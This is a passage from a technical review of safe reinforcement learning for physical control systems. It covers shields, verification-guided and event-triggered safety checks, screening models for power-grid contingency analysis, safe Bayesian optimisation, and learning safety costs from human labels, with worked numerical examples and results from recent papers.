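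A power grid has five minutes between decisions, enough time for about 500 checks at 0.59 seconds each. That is enough to check all 119 possible actions at the next step, but not all 14,161 possible sequences of two actions.

### Simulating the fallback

*Model predictive shielding* avoids both the table and the search through future choices. It simulates the proposed action and then several steps of the fallback controller. The action passes if the simulated system stays within its limits and reaches a terminal set. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts.

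Suppose the small tank is at level 1 and its valve is half open and working properly. If the policy proposes to leave the valve alone, the simulation reaches level 2, the fallback shuts the valve, and the action passes. If the policy proposes to open the valve further, the simulation reaches level 3 with the valve fully open. The action fails because the tank overflows a minute later, even though the fallback has begun to close the valve. The method needs one rollout per proposal, regardless of how many states the system has.

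The original method assumes an exact model with no randomness, and its fixed fallback can make it overcautious. A later version, dynamic model predictive shielding, replaces that fallback with a planner that also takes progress on the task into account. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, compared the two on four tasks in which a simulated vehicle had to avoid obstacles. Average returns ranged from −1.8 to 8.3 for the original and from 4.3 to 32.7 for the dynamic version, although individual runs varied widely. Neither violated any constraints at the end of training, but both had an exact model and no disturbances.

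If the plant is subject to random disturbances, one rollout is not enough, so a statistical version simulates many. Confirming a low risk takes a very large number. To show with 99% confidence that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000, the program needs about 46,000 rollouts without a failure.

### Recovery with a learned model

The *recovery-based shielding* that Goodall and Belardinelli propose in the same paper replaces these rollouts with a calculation, using Gaussian processes to model the plant's behaviour from data. The program uses their predictions and uncertainties to compute an ellipsoid that should contain the next state, then one for each later step under the fallback. The proposed action passes if all the ellipsoids lie within the limits and the last lies inside the set where the fallback can hold the system. Because the fallback is a linear rule, the calculation has explicit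 formulas, so demanding a lower risk doesn't take more computing time.

The allowed risk adds up over the steps, as in *RECREG*. If it is 1 in 10,000 per step, the bound for a 1,000-step run is 10%. The true risk could be higher than the theorem's bound, because the method sizes the ellipsoid using the bell curve for a single variable. With four variables, an ellipsoid meant to miss 0.01% of cases misses about 0.8%.

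Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks with noise and disturbances. At the end of training, it had no violations on any of them. On seven, it had the highest or joint highest return among the methods without violations. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model had enough data to estimate its own uncertainty well.

The method also assumes that engineers already have a fallback controller and a set of states in which it is proven to work. Proving this usually takes a fairly good model of the plant, so "unknown dynamics" is only partly accurate. A simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so, but the shield overrode the learned policy at every step.

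### When the model is out of date or missing

Suppose wear raises the chance that the tank's valve sticks from 10% to 30%. Leaving the valve half open at level 1 now carries a risk of 9% instead of 1%, but the old shield still allows it, even though its threshold is 5%.

An adaptive shield updates its model during operation. The 2020 paper by Könighofer and colleagues describes a version by Pranger and others that estimates the probabilities from observed outcomes and periodically computes a new shield. For the tank, the program would count failed attempts to close the valve. Six failures in 20 attempts would be strong evidence of a change, because a valve that still stuck 10% of the time would fail at least that often in only about 1% of cases. But the controller would have relied on the old shield for all 20 attempts. The 2022 paper by Könighofer and colleagues describes another approach,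 which is to prepare several models in advance, prove each one correct with respect to the safety requirement, and choose between them as data arrive, though this covers only changes that someone foresaw.

Learning a whole model with a guarantee takes much more data than updating one probability. The theorem that Goodall and Belardinelli prove in *RECREG* requires a number of visits to each combination of state and action that grows in proportion to

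(H / ε)² × number of states

where H is the horizon and ε the tolerance for error. For 100 states, 20 steps and a tolerance of 1%, this is 400 million visits per combination, before a constant and a logarithmic factor. Their experiments used far less data, so they support the method in practice but don't test this bound.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, dispense with the model and learn an estimate of future cost. Their shield mixes the policy's choice with the action that has the lowest estimated cost, in proportions that keep the expected cost within a budget. If the estimate is wrong by at most Δ, the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most

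2Δ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.05 could add 10 to the cost, which was the entire budget in four of the six tests. In those four, the cost stayed within the budget except during a few early steps in two of them. In the remaining two tests, the average cost was below the budget, but the spread between runs extended above it.

### What can break the guarantee

Even a correct proof covers only the model, the stated constraint and the state that the shield receives.

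The model may describe the real plant too coarsely. For example, if the program rounds a tank level of 2.9 units down to 2, the shield lets the valve stay half open and the tank overflows. Rounding up to 3 prevents this, because the shield then only allows the valve to close. Designers can make other parts of the model pessimistic too, for instance by assuming a slower valve or a stronger wind. Each assumption blocks some harmless actions, and too many can leave the controller with no useful actions.

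The constraint may also omit something that matters. G (level ≤ 3) is satisfied if the valve never opens, and a shield for it will not detect a leaking pipe. The shield can't force the tank to fill either, since no finite wait proves that the tank will never be full. At most, a shield can block actions that would make the goal impossible to reach. The review by Könighofer and colleagues gives the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination.

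Finally, the shield may receive the wrong state. If the level gauge could be off by one unit, a reading of 2 could mean any level from 1 to 3. A cautious shield allows only actions that are safe at all three levels, so if the valve is half open, the shield allows only closing it. This works as long as the error has a known limit. A gauge that has stopped moving, like the one at Buncefield, can be wrong by any amount, and the shield will keep allowing an open valve unless the model includes that fault or a second instrument reveals it.

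## Running the full check only where it is needed

Shields and other safety filters usually check every action, although most actions turn out to be safe. A controller can skip a check if its policy has already been proven safe in the current region, or if the last check showed that the system was too far from any limit to reach one yet. It can also screen every action with a fast, approximate model and run the full check only on the doubtful ones. Screening works for more kinds of constraint than the other two approaches, but it can let unsafe actions through.

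### Proving that a region needs no checks

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, Particle World, an agent with four distance sensors crosses a small arena. It must never take a step longer than the distance to the obstacle in the direction it is moving.

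The five best policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but an exact verifier found inputs that would make each of them hit an obstacle. A verifier considers every combination of inputs, including some that may never occur. A further test without a shield confirmed that these policies were unsafe. Their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%, low enough that 100 trials could have none.

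A full shield prevented all collisions. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions but made the program take 31 to 40 times as long to run. The slowdown is this large partly because the policy is a tiny network, with two layers of 16 units, that takes almost no time to run.

Verification-guided shielding finds out beforehand where the shield is unnecessary:

1. A program called ε-ProVe divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and tests random points in each. If all the points lead to safe actions, it provisionally labels the box safe. Otherwise it splits the box further or labels it unsafe.
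2. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, examines the provisionally safe boxes. It either proves that the policy acts safely everywhere in a box or finds a counterexample, and then the box counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. The merged boxes take in some safe inputs, which leads to unnecessary shield calls but no missed violations.
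4. A solver can condense the list of boxes into a logical formula. In the tests this made the lookup slightly slower, so the timings below leave it out.
5. During operation, the controller looks up whether the current input is in an unsafe box and runs the shield only if it is.

| Task | Running time, full shield | Running time, guided shield | Steps with the guided shield active | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
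| Particle World | 31.1–40.0× | 13.1–21.5× | 28.6–44.5% | 40.7–64.8% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 1.3–61.7% | 20.5–71.1% |

Exact verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors, while the other steps took minutes. Corsi and colleagues skipped it for Mapless Navigation, a more realistic robot task, and relied on ε-ProVe's statistical estimate instead. They also note that an obstacle can sit between two of that robot's laser beams, where no rule about sensor readings would cover it.

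The lookup takes time too. For one Mapless Navigation policy, the shield was active in only 1.3% of steps, which should have added about 5% to the running time. The measured increase was 60%, and most of it probably came from searching the list of boxes. A lookup like this would take negligible time compared with a check that takes 0.59 seconds.

The method is still a poor fit for the 59-line grid. Marabou proves statements about a neural network's inputs and outputs, such as "if the obstacle on the left is 0.2 units away, the step to the left is at most 0.2". The N−1 criterion depends on 59 power flows and has no such simple form, so a proof could cover only an approximation of it.

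### Why retraining voids the proof

The proof applies to one network with fixed weights. A training update changes the weights, which can change the network's output for any input, so a box that was safe before may contain an unsafe action afterwards. The shield remains valid because it doesn't depend on the policy, but the program has to recompute the boxes.

In Particle World, training updated the network every 4,096 steps, so a million steps would bring 244 updates. Verifying the network for two hours after each update would take about 20 days. The method therefore reduces the number of checks only after training, whereas the 59-line grid needs fewer checks during training.

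### Verifying one part of a large policy

Some robots follow written instructions using networks far too large for any exact verifier to check. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) present FEARL, a system that splits such a policy into two networks. A large network condenses camera images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, combines this list with readings from distance or position sensors and chooses the action.

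Verification covers only the small network, but it accounts for every possible list from the large one. Engineers could therefore retrain the large network without invalidating the proof, as long as they don't change the small one.

On three simulated tasks, the verifier certified between 79% and 99% of the input space, taking between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. With the shield active outside the certified region, no violations occurred, and the shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions. Even so, the share of successful runs fell from 80% to 68% in the variant with the most replacements.

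FEARL omits the exact verification step. Its guarantee is that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. A policy may spend much more than 0.5% of its time in that part, so the bound on the violation rate is

violation rate ≤ 0.005 × D × certified share of the input space

where D is the policy's highest concentration on any inputs, relative to spreading its time evenly over all of them. If D is 20 and the certified share is 80%, the bound is 8% of steps. The evidence for a much lower rate comes from the tests.

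A real robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with five in 18 runs without it. It reached its goal in 61% of runs either way. With only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%.

### How long a check stays valid

If a check measures how far the system is from a limit, the controller can calculate when it needs the next one. Let m be the margin, L the fastest rate at which any action can reduce it, and T the time a check takes. The next check can wait for

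m / L − T

At full inflow, the level in the 20 m fuel tank rises by 4 cm a minute, and the valve must start to close by 19.96 m. Suppose a check finds the level at 19.60 m. The margin is 36 cm, which the policy can't use up in less than nine minutes. If a check takes one minute, the next one can start eight minutes later. If the level is already at 19.92 m, the next check has to start immediately.

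Control engineers call a check *self-triggered* when the controller sets its time in advance, and *event-triggered* when the controller continuously monitors a simple quantity and starts the check once that quantity crosses a threshold. In *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025), Shangguan, Yang and colleagues use a safety margin to time updates near a limit and a stability criterion elsewhere. They tested their controller only in simulation.

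The formula works only if the check returns a margin and there is a known limit on how fast that margin can shrink. On a power grid, consumption usually changes gradually, but switching a line immediately changes the load on other lines. A grid check therefore stays valid for a while if the controller does nothing, but any new switching action needs its own check.

### Allowing for the computing time

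While a filter calculates a new action, the old one stays in force and the system keeps moving. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this delay for a filter based on a control barrier function. The old action needs enough margin to last until the new one is ready, and the new action needs extra margin because the filter calculates it for a state that is out of date by the time it takes effect.

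In a two-minute simulation of a spacecraft approaching a target, a filter that ran every 0.05 seconds solved 2,401 optimisation problems. The event-triggered filter solved 142, which is 94% fewer, and met the barrier condition throughout. It solved only four of the 142 for safety, and the rest because the action being applied had drifted too far from the main controller's output. A periodic filter that did not account for computing time temporarily broke the barrier condition, although the spacecraft stayed inside the safe set.

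The proof assumes a linear model, exact measurements and a known upper limit on computing time. With the bounds in this example, raising that limit from 50 milliseconds to more than about 61 would require more margin than the thrusters can guarantee.

### Letting the policy choose the interval

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, train a policy to choose both an action and how long to hold it. The reward includes a bonus for longer intervals. Before each action, a *run-time assurance* layer, a safety filter that can switch to a trusted backup controller, predicts the quantity that must stay within limits, such as a pendulum's angle q:

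predicted q = q + τ × (rate of change) + ½ τ² × (acceleration)

Here τ is the chosen interval. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the backup controller acts instead, for the shortest interval available. The layer makes one check per decision, so longer intervals mean fewer checks.

On a simulated pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the average intervals were 1.91, 1.45 and 3.51 times as long as with a standard self-triggered controller. A conventional controller with a fixed interval equal to the average lost control of all three systems within a few seconds, so the timing mattered more than the average. Training without the assurance layer shortened the intervals by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84.

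With these longer intervals, the pendulum's overall deviation from upright was about 23 times as large as with the standard self-triggered controller, though every run lasted the full 50 seconds. A user who needs precise control might prefer more frequent checks.

For these three systems, Haroon and colleagues prove that the backup controller moves a linearised model towards its target as long as the actuators stay within their limits. The proof fails for a more detailed quadrotor with 12 state variables, so the backup might not have worked there, but the policy never triggered it. All the tests were simulations of balancing around a known resting point.

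### Screening with a fast model

A screen is a fast, approximate test, such as a linear power-flow model or a learned filter. If the screen rates an action as clearly safe, the controller executes it. Otherwise, the controller runs the full check to determine whether the action is safe.

Suppose a screen for the 59-line grid takes 0.1 milliseconds and forwards 10% of proposals to the full check, which takes 590 milliseconds. The average time per proposal is

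0.1 + 0.10 × 590 = 59.1 milliseconds

A million training steps with one proposal each would then take 16 hours of checking instead of 6.8 days. A faster screen would hardly help, because almost all the remaining time is spent on the full check of forwarded cases.

When the screen wrongly forwards a safe action, the cost is 0.59 seconds of computing. When it wrongly passes an unsafe one, the full check never sees the action. Suppose 1% of proposals are unsafe and the screen misses 2% of these. With one decision every five minutes, or 105,120 a year, the controller executes

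105,120 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 21 unsafe actions a year

Without any check, about 1,051 actions would break the N−1 rule, so they would overload a line only if another line then failed.

The 21 unsafe actions are easy to avoid on this grid, because running the full check on every executed decision would take only 17 hours of computing over the year. A sensible design would use the screen during training, where a missed violation affects only a simulation, and the full check in operation. Doing without a screen is harder on the 9,241-bus European model, where one full check takes 93 seconds.

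Confirming a miss rate of 2% also takes many full checks. In this example, only about one in 4,500 of the actions that pass the screen is unsafe. To find ten unsafe actions by spot checks, engineers would have to run the full check on about 45,000 that passed, which takes over seven hours.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the screen predicts the highest line loading after any single outage and forwards an action if the prediction exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, it forwards more actions and misses fewer violations. The shares in this table are illustrative:

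| Threshold, as a share of the line's limit | Forwarded | Violations missed | Average time | Unsafe actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 29.6 ms | 53 |
| 90% | 10% | 2% | 59.1 ms | 21 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.5% | 177.1 ms | 5 |

Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux (2025), in *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems*, measured this trade-off in a planning study of a 73-bus grid. Each full simulation of a fault took about nine seconds on one processor core, and only about 3% of scenarios had any consequences for customers. One of their screening rules estimates how long a short circuit can last before generators fall out of step with one another, and skips the simulation only if this estimate exceeds the fault's actual duration by 50 milliseconds.

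Together with simple voltage and frequency tests, the screen caught 3,400 unsafe scenarios and missed 85, or 2.4%. But it also sent 62,400 of about 140,000 safe scenarios to the full check, mainly because the estimate ignored the voltage support that wind and solar plants can provide. Screening made the study 1.94 times as fast, compared with about 20 times for a perfect screen. In total, the screen sent 46% of scenarios to the full check. If the screen for the 59-line grid did the same, the average check would take 270 milliseconds instead of 59 milliseconds.

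Sabot and colleagues then relaxed the margin. At 50 milliseconds, the screen missed 4.0% of the total risk (the frequency of failures multiplied by their cost). With no margin, it missed 9.3% and the study ran 2.75 times as fast. At minus 20 milliseconds, it missed 16.6% and the study ran 3.49 times as fast. Moving the threshold doesn't make the screen more accurate, and Sabot and colleagues conclude that larger savings would require better stability indicators.

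### Screening the actions or the outages

A screen can also shorten the list of actions a controller considers. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), a neural network predicts the overload risk after each switching action, and the program uses the predictions to select a few candidates. The method balanced control quality and running time well on three simulated grids, but specialised methods controlled a 118-bus grid better.

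Another option is to check every action against fewer outages. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) point out that fast rankings of outages usually don't guarantee that the worst ones stay on the list, in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*. They train a generative model to propose severe combinations of failures for the grid's current state. The operator chooses an acceptable probability of missing severe cases, which determines how many proposals to check with a full power flow calculation.

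A filter can reject an action after finding one harmful outage. If each proposed outage independently had a 5% chance of being harmful whenever a harmful one exists, 90 proposals would have a 99% chance of including at least one. An exhaustive check of triple failures on the 59-line grid would cover 32,509. The 5% is hard to justify, especially for unusual grid conditions. On test grids of up to 118 buses, Mai and colleagues found more severe outages than random sampling did with the same number of power-flow calculations.

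### When the average fits but the deadline doesn't

Screening reduces the average time per decision but slightly increases the maximum, because a doubtful action goes through both tests. Suppose the robot with 10 milliseconds per decision and a 50-millisecond check uses a 0.1-millisecond screen that forwards 10% of actions. The average falls to 5.1 milliseconds, but every forwarded action still misses its deadline.

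The same thing can happen on the European grid model. If a controller compares twenty candidates and the screen forwards 10% of them on average, the full checks take an average of 186 seconds, which is under five minutes. Checking four candidates takes 372 seconds, which is too long. If the screen forwarded each candidate independently, it would forward four or more in 13% of decisions.

Doubtful cases tend to occur together. When a grid is heavily loaded, almost every switching action may look risky, so the screen might forward all twenty candidates, and the checks would take 31 minutes. Self-triggered checking has a similar weakness, because the permitted interval between checks shrinks as the system approaches a limit.

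A controller with a fixed deadline therefore needs something safe to do when a check hasn't finished. The predictive and sampling filters store a backup plan for this. On a grid, where doing nothing is not always safe, the program could run the full check on one default action ahead of time, using forecast conditions, and apply that action whenever time runs out.

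## Constraints known only from measurements or human labels

Most of the methods so far depend on a program that can check an action, even if each check takes minutes. Some constraints have no such program, so a laboratory has to measure the impurity in a product, for example, or an experienced driver has to say whether an overtaking manoeuvre was acceptable. Nobody can collect 100,000 of these measurements or labels overnight, and someone usually has to run the real system to get each one, which can itself do damage.

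### Trying only settings that look safe

*Bayesian optimisation* tunes a few controller settings by experiment. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced a safe version, SafeOpt, which tries a setting only if even a pessimistic prediction of its performance is acceptable. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints separate from performance. The model is a Gaussian process, as in the ETH method, but it predicts the margin of each setting instead of the plant's response to each action.

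Suppose a reactor's product may contain at most 2% impurity. Running hotter makes more product but also more impurity. At 150 °C, which engineers already know to be safe, the laboratory measures 1.4%, a margin of 0.6 percentage points. The engineers assume beforehand that a typical margin is within 0.5 of zero, that the assay has a standard error of 0.05, and that the margins at two temperatures d degrees apart have a correlation of

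ρ = exp(−d² / 200)

After this one measurement, the Gaussian process gives

predicted margin = 0.99 × ρ × 0.6

standard deviation = 0.5 × √(1 − 0.99 × ρ²)

The pessimistic margin is the prediction minus two standard deviations.

| Temperature | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Pessimistic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 154 °C | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 155 °C | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
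| 156 °C | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.06 |

The algorithm may therefore try 155 °C but not 156 °C, although it predicts that both are safe. If the assay at 155 °C shows 1.6% impurity, the new calculation allows temperatures up to 158 °C.

SafeOpt doesn't always try the hottest permitted temperature. It considers the safe settings that might be the best, along with those whose measurement might prove further settings safe, and picks the one with the most uncertain prediction. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always tries the most promising safe setting. On random test functions, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it never tested unpromising settings at the edge of the safe region. (When a simulator exists, a similar model can choose simulations near a failure boundary, where unsafe trials do no harm.)

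### What the guarantee assumes

No algorithm can solve this problem without further assumptions (*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, 2025). SafeOpt needs at least one setting known to be safe. It also expands only in small steps, so if every temperature between 165 °C and 175 °C were unsafe, it would probably never find a better safe setting at 180 °C.

The constraint must also be smooth, and the engineers have to specify how smooth it is. If they had assumed that margins stay correlated over twice the distance, the first measurement would have allowed a jump to 160 °C. Berkenkamp and colleagues fix this assumption before the experiments begin. Adjusting it to the data during tuning can produce uncertainty bands that don't contain the true margin.

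The safety theorem guarantees with a chosen probability that the whole series of experiments is safe, but the band it requires can be too wide to be practical. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a band of two standard deviations in their flight tests, which roughly limits the risk of each experiment separately. If 30 experiments were all at the very edge of the band and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%. This is a worst case, because most experiments are further inside the band.

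MCLoSBO, a method from *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), bases safety on upper bounds for how fast the margin can change and how large the measurement error can be, which engineers may find easier to justify. If impurity rises by at most 0.1 points per degree and the assay is never wrong by more than 0.1 points, a measured margin of 0.6 points means the temperature can safely rise by (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 5 degrees. The guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, provided both bounds are correct.

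Finally, safe Bayesian optimisation can tune only a few settings. With 50 possible values for each, two settings have 2,500 combinations and six have almost 16 billion. A neural-network policy has thousands of weights, so the method is better suited to tuning a conventional controller, or perhaps the threshold of a learned filter.

### How it has performed

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two settings of a small quadrotor that had to move one metre sideways. They deliberately chose a permitted range that included settings certain to cause a crash. In 30 flights of five seconds each, their algorithm improved on a sluggish initial controller without trying an unsafe setting.

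Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on records of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. Bad electrode configurations are often painful in this setting. SafeOpt explored a large share of the configurations it could safely reach, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation soon chose unsafe ones. The test replayed existing data, so the algorithms' choices did not affect any animals.

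The most relevant recent industrial work is on cars, for which MCLoSBO was developed. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) review 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on real hardware, so the basic method is well established. They note that the field has no standard benchmark problems, which makes it hard to compare the safe variants.

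A practical weakness of SafeOpt is the number of experiments it needs. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) criticises it for tending to explore the whole safe region, including parts irrelevant to finding the best setting. If each experiment needs a four-hour assay, twenty unnecessary ones add more than three days.

### One label for a whole run

Reinforcement learning needs a cost for each step, but an expert may only label a whole run as safe or unsafe. If one of 1,000 steps was unsafe, the label doesn't show which one. The other 999 may have been harmless, and many of their states probably also occur in safe runs.

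Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use this overlap to find the guilty steps. Their algorithm, RLSF, assumes that the cost budget is known but the cost function isn't. It repeats the following:

1. The current policy produces a batch of runs.
2. The program converts each state into a short binary code that nearby states tend to share. If a run contains enough states whose codes have never appeared in the labelled data, the program shows it to the evaluator.
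3. The evaluator watches the run and labels each segment of it as safe or unsafe. A segment can be a single step or the whole run, and one unsafe step makes it unsafe.
4. Every step takes on the label of its segment, and a neural network learns to predict these labels.
5. The policy trains on the rewards and the predicted costs.

Step 4 deliberately gives many harmless steps the wrong label. Chirra and colleagues found that training was unstable with the more natural approach, which multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps are safe and compares the product with the label. Over 1,000 steps, even a 99% probability per step gives a product of 0.00004.

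With enough data, the network's estimate for a step approaches

(appearances in safe segments) / (appearances in safe and unsafe segments)

and the program counts the step as unsafe if this is below one half. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is zero. A harmless step that appears in 60 safe and 40 unsafe segments gets 0.6 and passes. Early in training, when most runs are unsafe, the same step might appear in 20 safe and 80 unsafe segments and cause a false alarm.

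In theory, RLSF's only errors are false alarms, so a policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. This requires the labels to be correct and to cover every state. Shorter segments reduce false alarms but need more labels.

### How many labels RLSF used

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks and three driving scenarios. On seven of the robot tasks, one label per run was enough, and the evaluator labelled between 647 and 4,170 runs on average. If watching and labelling a run took 30 seconds, this would take between 5 and 35 hours. A laboratory that needed four hours per result and ran one test at a time would take more than three months to produce 647 results.

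The other four robot tasks involved small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly, and RLSF needed a label for every step. On one of them, the evaluator labelled 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million steps. At one second per step, labelling them would take about 2,200 hours. In all of these tests, the evaluator was a script with access to the true cost function.

On seven of the 11 tasks, RLSF earned about 80% or more of the reward of a standard method given the true costs. When each selection method had about 2,000 labelled runs, choosing runs by novelty worked better than choosing them at random or by the network's uncertainty.

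Labels collected for one controller can sometimes be reused to train another. A cost function learned with a very simple simulated robot also worked for training a four-legged one on the same two tasks. The four-legged robot incurred no higher costs than when trained with the true cost function, but it earned 17% to 26% less reward. To transfer, the cost function had to rely only on information about the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles, and not on the robot's own movement.

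### Judging a step by what came before it

A step can also be acceptable early in a run and unacceptable later. If a run may contain at most 25 minor violations, the 26th makes it unsafe even though it is no worse than the first. RLSF evaluates each step separately from earlier steps, and must be given the limit on violations.

*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) learns both the costs and the budget from whole-run labels. Low and Kumar first tried estimating the two separately, but the labels don't determine both, because a run that costs 24 with a budget of 25 gets the same label as one that costs 34 with a budget of 35. On one task, a policy trained with separate estimates had an average true cost of 284, against a budget of 25.

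Their main method, TraCeS, instead estimates the probability that the run is still safe after each step. Suppose this probability goes from 0.98 after the first step to 0.98, 0.95 and 0.38. The cost of each step is the negative logarithm of the factor by which the probability changed:

| Step | Probability that the run is still safe | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
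| 3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The network assigns most of the cost to step 4. It keeps a short summary of the run so far, so it can assign the same action different costs at different times. Labels for partial runs help it locate the violation. If an evaluator labels the first 300 steps safe and the first 400 unsafe, the budget must have run out somewhere in steps 301 to 400.

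In tests, the largest costs usually fell within five steps after the true total exceeded the budget, with smaller peaks at other violations. The average true cost stayed below the budget on all 12 tasks. Low and Kumar also ran RLSF on eight of the tasks. TraCeS used fewer labelled runs on six of these, for example 2,993 instead of 6,690 on a hopping robot, and more on the other two. These counts appear to exclude the labelled data on which both methods trained beforehand. The target for TraCeS is that only 90% of runs be safe, because a stricter target makes the policy very conservative.

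### Comparing two runs

People may find it easier to say which of two runs was safer than to judge one alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* combines such comparisons with safe-or-unsafe labels. The standard model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each run a total cost C and assumes that

probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂))

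Comparisons reveal the order of the costs much better than their size. Suppose nine of a policy's ten runs have a true cost of 10 and the other has a cost of 200. The average is 29, above a limit of 20. A learned model that places the limit at zero might give the nine safe runs −0.4 each and the unsafe one 3. The model ranks and classifies every run correctly, but the average of its scores is −0.06, so the policy appears to satisfy the constraint.

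The 2026 method adds a *dead zone*, which trains the model to put unsafe runs well above the limit instead of just above it. If this raised the unsafe run from 3 to 4, the average would become 0.04 and the policy would fail. The table gives the results on a navigation task with a cost limit of 20.

| Source of the costs | Average reward | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|
| True cost function | 23.5 | 20.7 |
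| Comparisons with a dead zone | 23.4 | 18.5 |
| Comparisons without a dead zone | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 |

RLSF did far better on a similar task in its own paper, where it had a label for every step and a limit of 40. It earned 24.7 there, close to the 26.2 of a method given the true costs. The 2026 paper attributes the weak result to false alarms from longer segments, which fits what Chirra and colleagues found when they lengthened the segments.

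A dead zone that is too wide makes the policy overcautious. The program therefore adjusts the width during training by comparing the predicted share of unsafe runs with the share labeled unsafe in a small new batch. The method assumes that people label consistently, but real evaluators often don't.

### Results that arrive late

A controller that acts once a minute takes 240 actions while it waits for a four-hour assay. The training program has to attach the result to the state and actions at the time of sampling. If it used the time the result arrived, it would attribute the result to actions that could not have affected the sample. If material takes an hour to flow from the reactor to the sampling point, the program must use the state and actions from an hour before sampling.

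The delay also requires a wider margin. Suppose the reactor's impurity can rise by at most 0.05 points an hour and the operators take a sample every eight hours. Just before a new result arrives, the previous one describes the product as it was 12 hours earlier. The impurity could have risen by 0.6 points since then, which would use up the margin measured at 150 °C. Sampling every four hours would reduce the possible rise to 0.4 points, while halving the analysis time would reduce it only to 0.5.

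Between assays, many plants use a *soft sensor*, a model that estimates the missing quantity from instruments that report continuously, such as thermometers and flow meters. Engineers fit the model to past assays and correct it whenever a new result arrives. If the model estimated 1.5% when a sample was taken and the laboratory later reports 1.7%, the program might add half the difference, 0.1 percentage points, to later estimates. Adding the full difference would also add all of the assay's random error.

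The controller then has to keep the soft sensor's estimate below the limit by at least the sensor's likely error. If the limit is 2% and the error was below 0.15 percentage points in 95% of past samples, the controller could aim to keep the estimate under 1.85%. But a policy that gets more reward by running close to the limit will tend to move toward conditions where the soft sensor reads too low, just as it can exploit the errors of a learned filter.

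Past data can also bias the soft sensor. If operators always reduced the feed when the reactor got hot, the records contain no examples of a hot reactor at full feed. The model may have learned that heat does little harm, when the operators were preventing the harm. If a new policy leaves the feed unchanged when the reactor gets hot, no data supports the model's estimate.

### Conditions that no label covers

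The same thing happens to a learned cost function whenever the policy changes. Chirra and colleagues found that their network predicted labels less accurately on novel runs, and their guarantee doesn't apply to states without labels.

If the network underestimates how unsafe a new region is, the policy goes there and the evaluator's labels can correct the error, though only after some unsafe runs. If it overestimates the danger, the policy stays away, so no new labels arrive and the error can persist. RLSF became overcautious in this way when the program kept only its most recent labels.

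These methods therefore need new labels throughout training. Low and Kumar retrain their network on new runs for which its safety predictions are uncertain, mixed with older data to preserve what it has already learned. In the preference-based method, a cost function trained only on data collected in advance led to an average cost of 22.7 on the navigation task, above the limit of 20. With additional labels during training, the average fell to 18.5.

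RLSF's novelty test can miss a new condition because its binary code depends only on the direction of the state vector. Doubling every number in the vector leaves the code unchanged, so a tank with twice the level and twice the inflow of one already seen would not count as new. Adding a constant entry to the vector before calculating the code would make it possible to tell the two states apart.

RLSF also checks for novelty only after a run has finished, which is acceptable in a simulator. On a real plant, the controller should check before it acts and switch to a trusted fallback in unfamiliar conditions. Berkenkamp and colleagues take a similar approach when outside conditions change, for example when a robot's battery runs low. If the algorithm has no known safe setting for the new conditions, it can stop and query an expert. Otherwise, it can gradually extend the safe region from the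 settings already classified as safe.

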